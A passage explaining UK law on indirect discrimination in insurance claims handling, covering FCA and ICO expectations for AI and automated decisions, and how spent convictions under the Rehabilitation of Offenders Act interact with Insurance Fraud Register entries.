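In Essop (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to show *why* a practice disadvantages their group. Someone in group B could therefore challenge the insurer's rule without proving that biased checks had produced the records. Since 2024, the Equality Act 2010 has also let people outside the group sue if they suffer the same disadvantage, as the Court of Justice allowed in CHEZ.

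*Indirect Discrimination, Justification and Proportionality* contrasts a 1982 British ruling that demanded little of the defendant with a later EU decision that set a much higher standard by requiring the measure to be necessary. Under the modern test, an insurer would have to explain why asking for documents first would not be enough.

The Act's insurance exceptions are of little help to insurers in handling claims. The disability exception covers reasonable decisions that rely on information relevant to "the risk to be insured", from a source that the insurer can reasonably trust. That wording suits underwriting better than checking whether a pipe burst. The Act has no such exception for race. The equality regulator's draft code of practice for services, *Equality Act 2010* (2026), went before Parliament in May 2026.

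The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, requires them to handle claims promptly and fairly. Its Consumer Duty also requires them to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. In 2025, the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. An insurer that finds a gap in investigation rates between groups therefore has to work out for itself whether fraud records justify the gap, without a set limit on its size or a list of approved control variables.

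Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns in its guidance on AI that removing protected characteristics from a model may not prevent discrimination. But Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make more decisions this way if they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, but not to criminal-offence data. A fully automated refusal based on a fraud record may therefore be easier to defend in Britain than in the EU.

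### Spent convictions

Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a period without further offences. An insurance applicant can then answer questions as if the conviction did not exist, and the insurer cannot treat the answer as a lie. In England and Wales, an adult's fine becomes spent one year after conviction. A prison sentence of up to one year becomes spent one year after it ends, and a sentence of between one and four years becomes spent four years after it ends. A simple police caution is spent immediately.

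In the Netherlands, Kifid's *Uitspraak 2021-0649* (2021) applies the rule that insurance applicants have to disclose only the last eight years of their criminal past, and only if the insurer asks about it in unmistakable terms.

British rehabilitation periods can be much shorter than the five years that an entry stays in the Insurance Fraud Register. Suppose a court fines a driver for a false claim in March 2026, and her insurer registers her that month. From March 2027 she can tell other insurers that she has no convictions, but they can still find her in the register until March 2031. The Act treats her as if she had never committed the offence, but the register entry rests on the insurer's own finding, so it is less clear whether another insurer may use the entry against her. A driver who did the same thing but never went to court would have no conviction to become spent, and his entry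 would last the full five years.
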